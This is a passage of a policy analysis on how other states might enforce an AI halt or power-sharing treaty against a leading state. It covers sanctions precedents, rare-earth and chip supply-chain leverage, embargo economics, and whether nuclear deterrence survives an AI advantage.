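After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments attempted something similar against a much larger economy. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, excluded major Russian banks from international payments and stopped buying most Russian oil and coal. Their combined economies were more than 20 times the size of Russia's, but China and India did not join and bought much of the oil that Europe no longer bought.

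After a small contraction in 2022, Russia's economy grew by more than 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Economy in 2026* (2026). The growth came partly from a rebound and partly from a huge increase in state spending, much of it on the war. In 2025, growth fell to about 1 percent, and the state's oil and gas revenue was roughly a fifth below budget. The government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent to cover part of the shortfall.

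Insider.gr's *Η Ρωσία υποβαθμίζει σε 0,4% την πρόβλεψη για την ανάπτυξη του 2026* reports that Russia's economy shrank by 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and that Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak named Western sanctions as one cause of the weak outlook, along with labour shortages and excessive state spending. The economy then recovered a little, and President Putin told an investment forum on 1 December that output had grown by 0.8 percent over the first nine months and that unemployment was 2.2 percent, according to Xinhua's *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 0.9 percent in both 2026 and 2027, according to Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth* (2026).

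These figures make Russia's economy look healthier than it is, because a tank counts towards output even if a Ukrainian drone destroys it a week later. They also can't show how fast Russia would have grown without sanctions. But the sanctions have not ended the war in almost five years, and *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* finds that their average effect on Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries was relatively small.

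Some of the recent damage to Russia's economy has come from weapons rather than sanctions. Ukrainian strikes on refineries, ports and other industrial sites helped slow growth from 1.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 0.9 percent in the third, according to Charter'97's *Russia's Economy Is Beginning To Stall Due To Ukrainian Attacks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Russia refined 18 percent less oil. High world energy prices offset part of the loss. An AI leader with something the world wanted as much as oil could expect similar help from countries outside the coalition.

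### China's rare-earth controls

China has had more success with a much narrower measure, curbs on rare earth exports. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities in magnets, electric motors, missiles and chips. China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

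In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. On 9 October it announced a far broader rule, which covered foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October.

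China suspended the October rule for a year and kept the April licences. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 (*China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*). The United States also postponed a rule that would have extended its blacklist of Chinese companies to the subsidiaries they control (Antena 3, *China ridică temporar restricțiile*).

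It is hard to say how much of this was due to rare earths, because both sides made threats and concessions. China also agreed to resume buying American soybeans. But the postponed blacklist rule was a security measure, which Washington would not normally trade away. The American economy is also about 50% larger than China's at market exchange rates. The episode is good evidence that a state can put pressure on a larger economy if it controls an input the other cannot quickly replace.

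However, Trump refused to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the most advanced available at the time. Control of rare earths gave China enough leverage to change American tariffs and delay a regulation, but not enough to get the technology that Washington considered most important for the AI race. Abandoning superintelligence would be a far greater concession for A than any of these.

China has kept up the pressure on the United States. It has extended the suspension of the October rule only to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 20 percent below their 2022–24 average, according to customs data in Channel 24's *Торгова війна на паузі*. Each new restriction gives American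 companies a reason to find other suppliers, so China's leverage will shrink if it keeps using it. B and C would have the same problem with any input they withheld from A before a serious breach.

### What complete isolation would cost

Suppose the remaining parties went much further than this and persuaded the whole world to stop trading with A. Trade economists have a simple formula for the loss. If a country spends a share *m* of its money on imports, losing all of them reduces its real income by

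1 − (1 − *m*)^(1/*e*),

where *e* measures how easily buyers can switch to domestic goods. The United States spends about 8 cents of every dollar on imports. With *e* at 5, a common estimate for the long run, it would lose only 1.7 percent of its income. With *e* at 1 the loss would be 8 percent, and with *e* at 0.5 about 15 percent. An embargo therefore hurts most at the beginning, before companies have had time to find substitutes.

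Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare reviewed more detailed estimates in *The US Gains from Trade* (2018) and found a range of 2 to 8 percent of GDP for the United States. In an earlier study, *Trade Theory with Numbers* (2014), they put the loss for China at about 3 percent to well over 10 percent, depending on the model. The higher figures come from models where factories need one another's products, so a missing part can hold up several industries. That study used data from 2008, when China depended more on trade than it does today.

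The American embargo of 1807 is one rough check on these models. That December, President Jefferson banned American ships from foreign trade, and the country was almost completely isolated for over a year. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) estimates that this cost about 5 percent of national income, at a time when exports and shipping earned about 13 percent. The loss was smaller than the income from trade because some goods still got through and Americans began to make things they had previously imported. But an economy of farms and workshops could replace its imports much more easily than one that makes advanced electronics.

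Losses of this size would be painful for an ordinary government, but a fast-growing economy could make them up quickly. Suppose isolation immediately takes away a share *L* of A's output, and what is left grows at a steady rate *g*. Output returns to its old level after

−ln(1 − *L*)/*g* years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Output lost | At 3% growth | At 10% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
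| 2% | 8 months | 2.4 months | 3.5 weeks |
| 8% | 2.8 years | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 30% | 12 years | 3.6 years | 14 months |
| 50% | 23 years | 6.9 years | 2.3 years |

No large economy has grown by 30 percent a year, though some economists think very advanced AI could make that possible. At that rate, A would recover from a loss at the top of Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's range for the United States in a little over three months. Even a loss as severe as Iraq's would take only 2.3 years to make up, compared with the 6.2 years that successful sanctions against a military power have lasted on average.

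Even after A's output returned to its old level, A would still be poorer than if it had broken the treaty and kept its trade. But when A decides whether to comply, it will compare isolation with staying in the treaty. Suppose its economy would grow by 3 percent a year if it complied and 30 percent if it did not. If isolation cut its output by 8 percent, A would overtake the output it could have had under the treaty in less than four months, and if the cut were 30 percent, it would take about 16 months. An embargo that would deter a slow-growing state could therefore be a small loss for A.

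The calculation assumes that isolation lowers A's output once and does not change its growth rate. That assumption is wrong if the growth depends on something A has to import, such as AI chips. Suppose the embargo also cuts A's growth from 30 percent a year to 3 percent. After five years, A's economy would be only 7 percent larger than before the embargo, instead of about four times as large. The remaining parties would therefore gain far more from blocking the input A's growth depends on than from stopping the rest of its trade.

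Isolation can also slow growth by cutting a country off from foreign ideas. Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers model this effect in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022) by assuming that countries learn from the goods they import. They find that splitting the world into two trading blocs could reduce welfare in some regions by as much as 12 percent. Poorer regions lose most because they have the most to learn from richer ones. In a split between A and everyone else, A would have the most advanced technology, so the remaining parties might lose more from this effect than A would.

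### The cost to the remaining parties

Hufbauer and colleagues could usually treat the sender's own losses as minor, because its economy was so much larger than the target's. Senders facing a leader may instead have the smaller economy. Suppose B and C have a combined output of 1,000 and A has 3,000, and that trade between them is worth 30 a year to each side. Stopping it costs A 1 percent of its output and costs B and C 3 percent. If A's economy then doubles, its loss falls to half a percent, while theirs stays at 3 percent. In past attempts to weaken a target's military potential, senders bore higher costs on average when they succeeded than when they failed, so B and C should not expect a cheap embargo to be enough.

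Dependence on A's AI services would make this much worse. Suppose companies, hospitals and ministries in B use A's AI so widely that it raises the country's output by 10 percent. Losing it would cut output by about 9 percent, which is more than most estimates of what the United States would lose from complete isolation. If the AI later raises output by half, losing it would cut output by a third, and B would need more than 13 years of 3 percent growth to recover.

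A could itself switch off the services the day B joined an embargo. Trump's threat to ban software exports was an early example of this kind of retaliation, and according to Tom's Hardware, such a ban could have hurt China more than the tariffs. B would also have less time to adjust than with most goods, because it could not stockpile a service that runs in someone else's data centres the way a country can store months of metal or fuel.

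This complicates Davidson's advice that middle powers should gain leverage by using a lot of American AI. As A's economy grows, it needs its foreign customers less, while they may come to depend more on its services.

B and C could protect themselves by keeping their own AI systems on their own hardware, even if these are less capable. They would have to pay for these systems while A was still complying, and companies that used them would be at a disadvantage against foreign rivals using A's. Governments would therefore have to subsidise the domestic systems, or require essential services to use them, years before knowing whether A would ever break the treaty.

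## Supply-chain evidence: cutting off AI chips

AI chips are the most promising input to withhold from a fast-growing leader because several countries share the work of making them, and only one or two companies know how to do some of the steps.

### Who holds each step in 2026

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips. Their lead in chip design overall is smaller, with 51 percent of the global total compared with the European Union's 10 percent (Evertiq, 2025). In about 2021, American suppliers had 96 percent of the market for the specialised software that designers use to lay out a chip's transistors, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Lin thinks design may be hard to monopolise because software is much easier to transfer than machinery. China already has its own chip designers.

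A factory then uses light to print the design onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost about $150 million each and which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can produce chips close to the frontier, but less reliably and at higher cost. ASML depends on a few hard-to-replace suppliers. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf provide its mirrors and lasers, and ASML's subsidiary in San Diego is the only place that assembles the light source, according to *Supply chain geometry*, an online account of the industry. Factories also need dozens of other tools, most of them American or Japanese.

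*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) repeats an estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92 percent of the most advanced chips. Samsung in South Korea makes most of the rest. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate that market. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package.

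Memory is currently the scarcest of these components. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three suppliers have effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the four largest American AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. So when processors run short, AI companies can outbid phone makers for them, but getting more memory or packaging requires new production lines.

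Finally, data centres need electricity. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, where developers often wait years for grid connections and gas turbines. An embargo could delay some power equipment, such as turbines, but it could not cut off electricity that a country generates itself.

Past projects give a rough idea of how long each step takes to replace. Within about a year, TSMC expanded its packaging capacity enough to ease a severe shortage. Its first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production, even with the company's own engineers in charge. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin using EUV in mass production until around 2019.

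| Step | Main holders | Could others deny it to the United States? | Could others deny it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States | No | Partly |
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with German and American parts | Yes | Yes |
| Other factory tools | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Partly | Partly |
| Advanced processors | Taiwan, South Korea | Mostly | Mostly |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Mostly | Mostly |
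| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Mostly | Partly |
| Electricity | Each country for itself | No | No |

### Cutting off the United States

Suppose A is the United States, and the remaining parties include China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Taiwan could cut off most of A's supply of new processors and packaging within months, and South Korea could cut off most of A's supply of memory. If the Netherlands refused to sell EUV machines, the effect would be slower, because factories in America would keep using the ones they have until they needed parts or wanted to expand.

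A needs every step of the chip supply chain, so one determined supplier could do great damage alone. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each had an independent 20 percent chance of cutting A off, the chance that at least one would do so is 49 percent. In this respect, chip denial is easier to organise than a general trade embargo, which A could evade through any country that did not join.

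But A could also concentrate its threats and offers on these few suppliers. To join a cutoff, Taiwan would have to side with China against the US, whose weapons and support it relies on to deter a Chinese attack. South Korea relies on an American alliance too. Both would lose most of their AI business. When US controls closed the Chinese market to HBM makers, growing American demand more than made up for the lost sales, but no other buyers could replace American ones so quickly.

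If the Dutch refused to supply A, A could also retaliate within the supply chain by stopping ASML from building EUV machines for anyone. Only about 13 percent of ASML's spending on suppliers goes to the United States, according to *The Fab visualizations*, but that share includes the light source, made in San Diego, and an EUV machine is useless without it. Späth reports that Washington has already threatened to withhold American components to press the Netherlands to refuse export licences for China.

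By Lin's figures, American companies also make 90 percent of the tools that heat wafers rapidly during production and all of the electrochemical coating tools. If supplies stopped, TSMC and the Korean memory makers would keep the tools they own but would soon need spare parts and servicing. The legal basis for a cut-off already exists. As Domino Theory explains, US law claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, including some of ASML's DUV machines.

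A could still make some chips at home. Intel has advanced factories there, and A could take over TSMC's plants in Arizona. Because AI uses a small share of the world's advanced processors, A could replace much of its lost supply by diverting domestic production from phones and laptops. Memory and packaging would be harder to replace. The United States has only 3 percent of the world's assembly, testing and packaging capacity, according to Evertiq, and Micron makes most of its HBM in Asia. The remaining parties should therefore concentrate on cutting off memory and packaging.

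### Cutting off China

If A is China, the remaining parties control more of the chip supply chain, but they have already used much of their leverage. According to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, American officials persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 not to renew the licence for exporting EUV machines to China, before any had arrived there. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It has tightened the rules several times since, and China has found ways around each version.

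One way around the controls was to buy early. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new controls closed that market. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses eight stacks, so those shipments were enough for almost 900,000 chips. China also stocked up on chipmaking machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that most of the immersion DUV systems ASML sold in 2024 went to China. These are ASML's most capable machines below EUV.

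Smuggling brought in more chips. CNAS put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Legal sales have been hard to police too. The US Commerce Department cleared New Matrix to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but New York Times reporters found an empty building at the company's address, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

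Renting computing power abroad was a bigger gap. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US officials previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

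The rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200 chips. If the rule worked perfectly and smuggling also stopped, China would lose about 40 percent of the computing power in the forecast. If China's supply were otherwise growing 3.3-fold a year, that loss would set it back only five months.

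In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, and began considering sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. By mid-July a US official reported only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

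By then Beijing was restricting imports to protect its own chip industry. When deliveries began, it let buyers bring only a small part of their allowance into mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then announced that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

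A government that turns away foreign chips during a shortage is accepting slower progress now so that an embargo will hurt it less later. If A did this after signing a treaty, B and C should take it as a warning.

China's own AI chip production is still far behind. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's output in 2026 would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that three quarters of the computing performance in its sample of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent was in China.

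The gap in AI models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls may have kept this gap from closing, but nobody knows how large it would be without them. Chinese companies have also learned from American models and research, but a state with a decisive lead would have nobody ahead of it to learn from.

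These results should worry B and C if China becomes the leader. China would have taken the lead despite years of chip controls, so it would need foreign chips less than it does now. B and C could still try to cut off DUV machines, spare parts and servicing. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would require allies to follow American controls on chipmaking equipment. China would probably respond by withholding rare earths. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. So China's ability to retaliate has already limited chip denial while China is still behind.

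### The chips A already has

An embargo stops new chips from reaching A, but the chips A already owns keep running unless they have remote locks built in. MIRI proposes that a coalition deny chips to states outside a halt treaty. It expects those states' supply to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but gives no figure for how fast.

The best public data on failures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Faulty chips interrupted training 148 times, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 percent a year. The true rate was probably lower, since operators can fix some faults with a restart.

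Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, but many chips last longer. Google said in 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. Companies normally retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity and floor space. Under an embargo, A would have fewer new chips to replace its old ones, so it would keep the old ones running.

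Most of A's chips would also be nearly new. If its total computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of it comes from chips less than a year old. If B and C impose the embargo a year late, A starts with 3.3 times as much computing power as it would have had. At a loss of 20 percent a year, A would take more than five years to lose that extra capacity.

B and C could reach only chips on foreign soil. The new American rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them to serve Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the United States were the leader, its companies' overseas data centres would be exposed in the same way.

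### Falling behind while still advancing

A's capabilities depend on its algorithms as well as its chips. *Effective compute* combines the two, so an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the hardware. Suppose an embargo reduces A's installed capacity by 20 percent a year, while better algorithms cut the computing power A needs for a given result to a third each year. A's effective compute still grows 2.4-fold a year (0.8 × 3). If a rival has the same algorithms and its hardware grows fivefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold. A quickly loses ground to its rival but continues to move towards superintelligence.

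Given Meta's failure data, the assumption about wear favors the enforcers. It also matters less than it seems, because even if A lost half its chips every year, its effective compute would still grow by 50 percent.

The fivefold rate for the rival is probably too high. It roughly matches the past growth of the largest training runs, which companies achieved partly by giving a single run a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's total AI computing power had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the rival's effective compute would grow about tenfold a year.

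The rate of algorithmic progress matters most and is the least certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is close to a threefold improvement each year, with a plausible range from about 1.8-fold to more than fivefold. The table shows how long A would take to achieve various increases in effective compute under these assumptions.

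| Increase A needs | No embargo, algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Embargo, algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Embargo, algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 10 months | 1.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 100-fold | 2 years | 5.3 years | 12.6 years |

A's algorithms might improve more slowly under an embargo, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other development work rather than for the final training of the models it released. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could explain grew with the scale of the model, and that small models had improved much more slowly. The historical rate of algorithmic progress may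 therefore be too high an estimate for a country that is losing chips. If A's algorithms improved by less than 25 percent a year, they would not make up for the loss of 20 percent of its chips in a year.

However, A could compensate by giving its researchers chips that now serve customers. Späth cites a forecast that running finished models will overtake training as the main use of data centres by 2030. If half of A's capacity served customers and A moved it all to research, its research computing would double almost at once, enough to offset three years of wear. Its companies and citizens would lose AI services, but a government that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept that.

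MIRI thinks a rogue state would need many years of research on algorithms to offset the coalition's advantage in computing power. That is reasonable for a country with few chips, but A might have more chips than all its opponents combined when the embargo began.

Whether an embargo erodes A's lead also depends on what the remaining parties do with their own chips. Suppose A starts with five times as much computing power as its closest rival, roughly the American lead over China in Pilz and colleagues' sample. If the rival's hardware grows 3.3-fold a year while A's shrinks by 20 percent a year, the rival catches up in about 14 months. During that time, A's effective compute still grows 2.7-fold, which may be enough to finish the system.

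To catch up this way, the rival has to race, which B and C have promised not to do under a halt treaty. If they keep that promise and also stop improving their algorithms, A's lead over them grows 2.4-fold a year even while the embargo works as planned. Denying A chips therefore gives B and C more time to use another method against A, but it can restore the balance only if they break the treaty themselves. Even then, A could interfere by withholding the parts and tools their factories need. If their computing power stopped growing while A's shrank by 20 percent a year, A's fivefold lead would last seven years.

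### Routes to self-sufficiency

B and C would lose most of this leverage if A could make advanced chips entirely at home. China is trying hardest to do this, out of necessity. Chinese suppliers provided about 35 percent of the equipment in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The government reportedly requires at least half the equipment in new production lines to be Chinese. No Chinese toolmaker sells an EUV lithography machine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that lithography remains one of Chinese toolmakers' weakest areas, though they are steadily gaining market share in deposition and etching machines.

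China does have a prototype. Späth says former ASML engineers reverse-engineered an EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, though it was unclear in June 2026 whether the prototype fully worked. Reuters, which revealed the project in December 2025, reported that the government wanted working chips by 2028 but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A working machine would not be enough to match ASML. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China’s Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) argues that ASML's greatest advantages are its network of suppliers and three decades of data from factories using its machines.

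American officials have also claimed that a complete ASML machine reached China. According to The Economist, they have published no evidence, and many industry experts think this highly unlikely, though some believe components may have got through. Huawei has been making better chips without EUV, and TechSpot reports that it has narrowed the gap with TSMC.

The United States already has more of the supply chain than China. It leads in chip design and in many factory tools, and it has EUV machines and advanced factories on its soil. It still needs much more memory and packaging capacity, and it would have to maintain its EUV machines without ASML's help. There is no public estimate of how long it would take to fill these gaps under a full embargo, but it would probably take the United States less time than China because its factories are already running.

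Advanced AI could speed up chip development in either country. Google says that its AlphaChip system has helped lay out several generations of its AI chips, although some researchers dispute how much better it is than earlier software. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit, and engineers adopted the change for a future chip. These improvements are useful, but they affect only the design step, and an American leader would already have the design ability it needs. For China, better designs could partly make up for weaker factories.

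AI would have to do much more to replace the factories themselves. Someone still has to pour concrete, polish mirrors, install thousands of machines and run wafers through them until most of the chips work. AI could plan this better and find faults sooner, and capable robots might eventually shorten construction. But there is no public example of AI greatly reducing the time to build an advanced chip factory.

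If a factory still takes three and a half years to build, and A needs a tenfold increase while its algorithms improve threefold a year, A would finish before the factory opened. If it needs a hundredfold increase, new factories could make up for the embargo well before the 5.3 years were up. A could also start building them while still complying with the treaty and describe them as ordinary industrial policy. B and C would then have to decide whether to object to factories that the treaty allowed, while A could still buy everything it needed from those two states.

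## Military analysis: whether threats of force survive an AI advantage

A chip embargo would slow A without stopping it, so B and C may consider force. They could threaten A in three ways. While A is still building its system, they could threaten to destroy the data centres. Once A has its advantage, they could threaten to attack unless it shuts the system down or shares control as it promised. Or they could give up on enforcing the treaty and threaten only to retaliate if A attacks them.

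Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of preventive sabotage already restrains the leading states, since any of them that tried to build superintelligence alone could expect cyberattacks or even missile strikes from its rivals. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that a government would carry out such an attack, because it would fear escalation and might never see a clear red line to enforce. In Delaney's estimate, even if China expected an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, there would be only a 60 percent chance of China setting the project back by six months or more. Delaney puts the overall chance that such threats and attacks slow AI development by that much at about 25 percent.

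### Why retaliation stays credible for longer

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of nuclear strategy, distinguished *deterrence*, which aims to keep an opponent from doing something, from *compellence*, which aims to make it do something. Compellence is usually harder. B can deter A from invading by staying ready and waiting, but to compel A to shut down its system, B has to set a deadline and start a war if A misses it.

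Suppose B would lose 100 units in a nuclear war and 40 by living with A's forbidden superintelligence. If A ignores the deadline, B does better to accept the loss of 40 than to attack and lose 100. A can work this out too, so B's threat to attack is not credible. A threat to retaliate against an invasion is more credible. If A's army is about to overthrow B's government, B has already lost, say, 90. Nuclear retaliation would add only 10 to that loss, and the government might well accept that.

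A can also be deterred by retaliation it thinks is unlikely. If A would gain 5 by conquering B and lose 100 in nuclear retaliation, any chance of retaliation above 5 percent makes its expected loss from invading larger than its expected gain.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, applies this reasoning to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. His main example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a state like that would have needed a strong ally to resist a determined great power. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim regime stop its weapons programme. Fearon concludes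 that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

This helps B and C stay independent, but it does little to enforce the treaty. A can break a halt treaty by running computers on its own soil, or a power-sharing treaty by no longer inviting the joint council to meetings. Neither is an attack that would call for retaliation. B and C could therefore keep A's army out for decades after losing any means of making A comply with the treaty.

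Threats to retaliate are also less credible against attacks that stop short of conquest. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, expect AI to produce "superweapons". Some, such as new kinds of drones or a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure all at once, would give their owner *subnuclear dominance*, the ability to subdue rivals without touching their nuclear forces. Others would give it a *strategic monopoly* by neutralizing those nuclear forces as well. With subnuclear dominance, A could black out B's cities for a week, and B would have to decide whether that was worth a nuclear war. With a strategic monopoly, A would not have to fear retaliation even if it invaded.

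### What AI would have to defeat

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to neutralize a rival's second-strike force. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once (strategists call this a *splendid first strike*), disable the networks that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. A real attack would probably combine all three.

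Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear forces were becoming easier to attack even without advanced AI. (*Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.) States have protected their weapons mainly by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them. Lieber and Press calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017, because guidance had improved. They thought better sensors were making hidden weapons easier to find. More accurate weapons can also be much smaller, so an attack would kill fewer civilians and a government might be less reluctant to order one.

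Silos don't move, so the survival of a second-strike force depends mostly on submarines and mobile launchers. Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. The attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles for vessels so quiet that they sometimes collide. It would also have to find them all at once, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could help by steering underwater drones and by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites that look for surface wakes. The defender could respond with jamming, decoys and recordings of submarine noise. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

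Submarines have not always been safe. For much of the Cold War, American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines from port and throughout their patrols, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is America buying nuclear weapons to win a war* (2024). The Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all, but it kept an advantage for years because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

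Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because satellites and intercepted signals already supply more data than human analysts can read. The attacker could bombard the whole area each truck might have reached, without knowing its exact location. AI would help by shrinking these areas until the attacker had enough warheads to cover them all. Many countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks or drive faster. In a crisis, it could also shoot down some of the satellites.

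Missile defence has to stop whatever survives. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and it can release decoys that cost much less than the interceptors fired at them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could get better at telling warheads from decoys, though it would have to learn from missile tests that the other side could stage to mislead it. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Fearon points out that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into A, as traffickers do with drugs, or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

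An attacker might do better to stop the launch order from getting through. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. An intrusion might delay a response long enough to help the rest of the attack. But A couldn't test its malware on the real network, because B might mistake the test for the start of a war. Some states have also arranged to retaliate without an order. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger a launch if its leaders were dead.

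### Limits of computation and cost

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has a more general reason for doubt, which Herbert Lin (2025) explains in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name. First, some sensor data will be faulty or planted, and collecting more does not tell a computer which data to ignore. Second, many different arrangements of the enemy's forces could produce the same readings. Each new reading rules some out but also lengthens the calculation, which may soon take more time than any computer has before the trucks move again.

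Lin points out that the second argument applies to the worst case. Typical cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough for an ordinary battle. But B decides where to hide its weapons, so it will try to give A the worst case. An approximate answer is also less useful when a single missed submarine could destroy dozens of A's cities. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding, because AI can design better deceptions.

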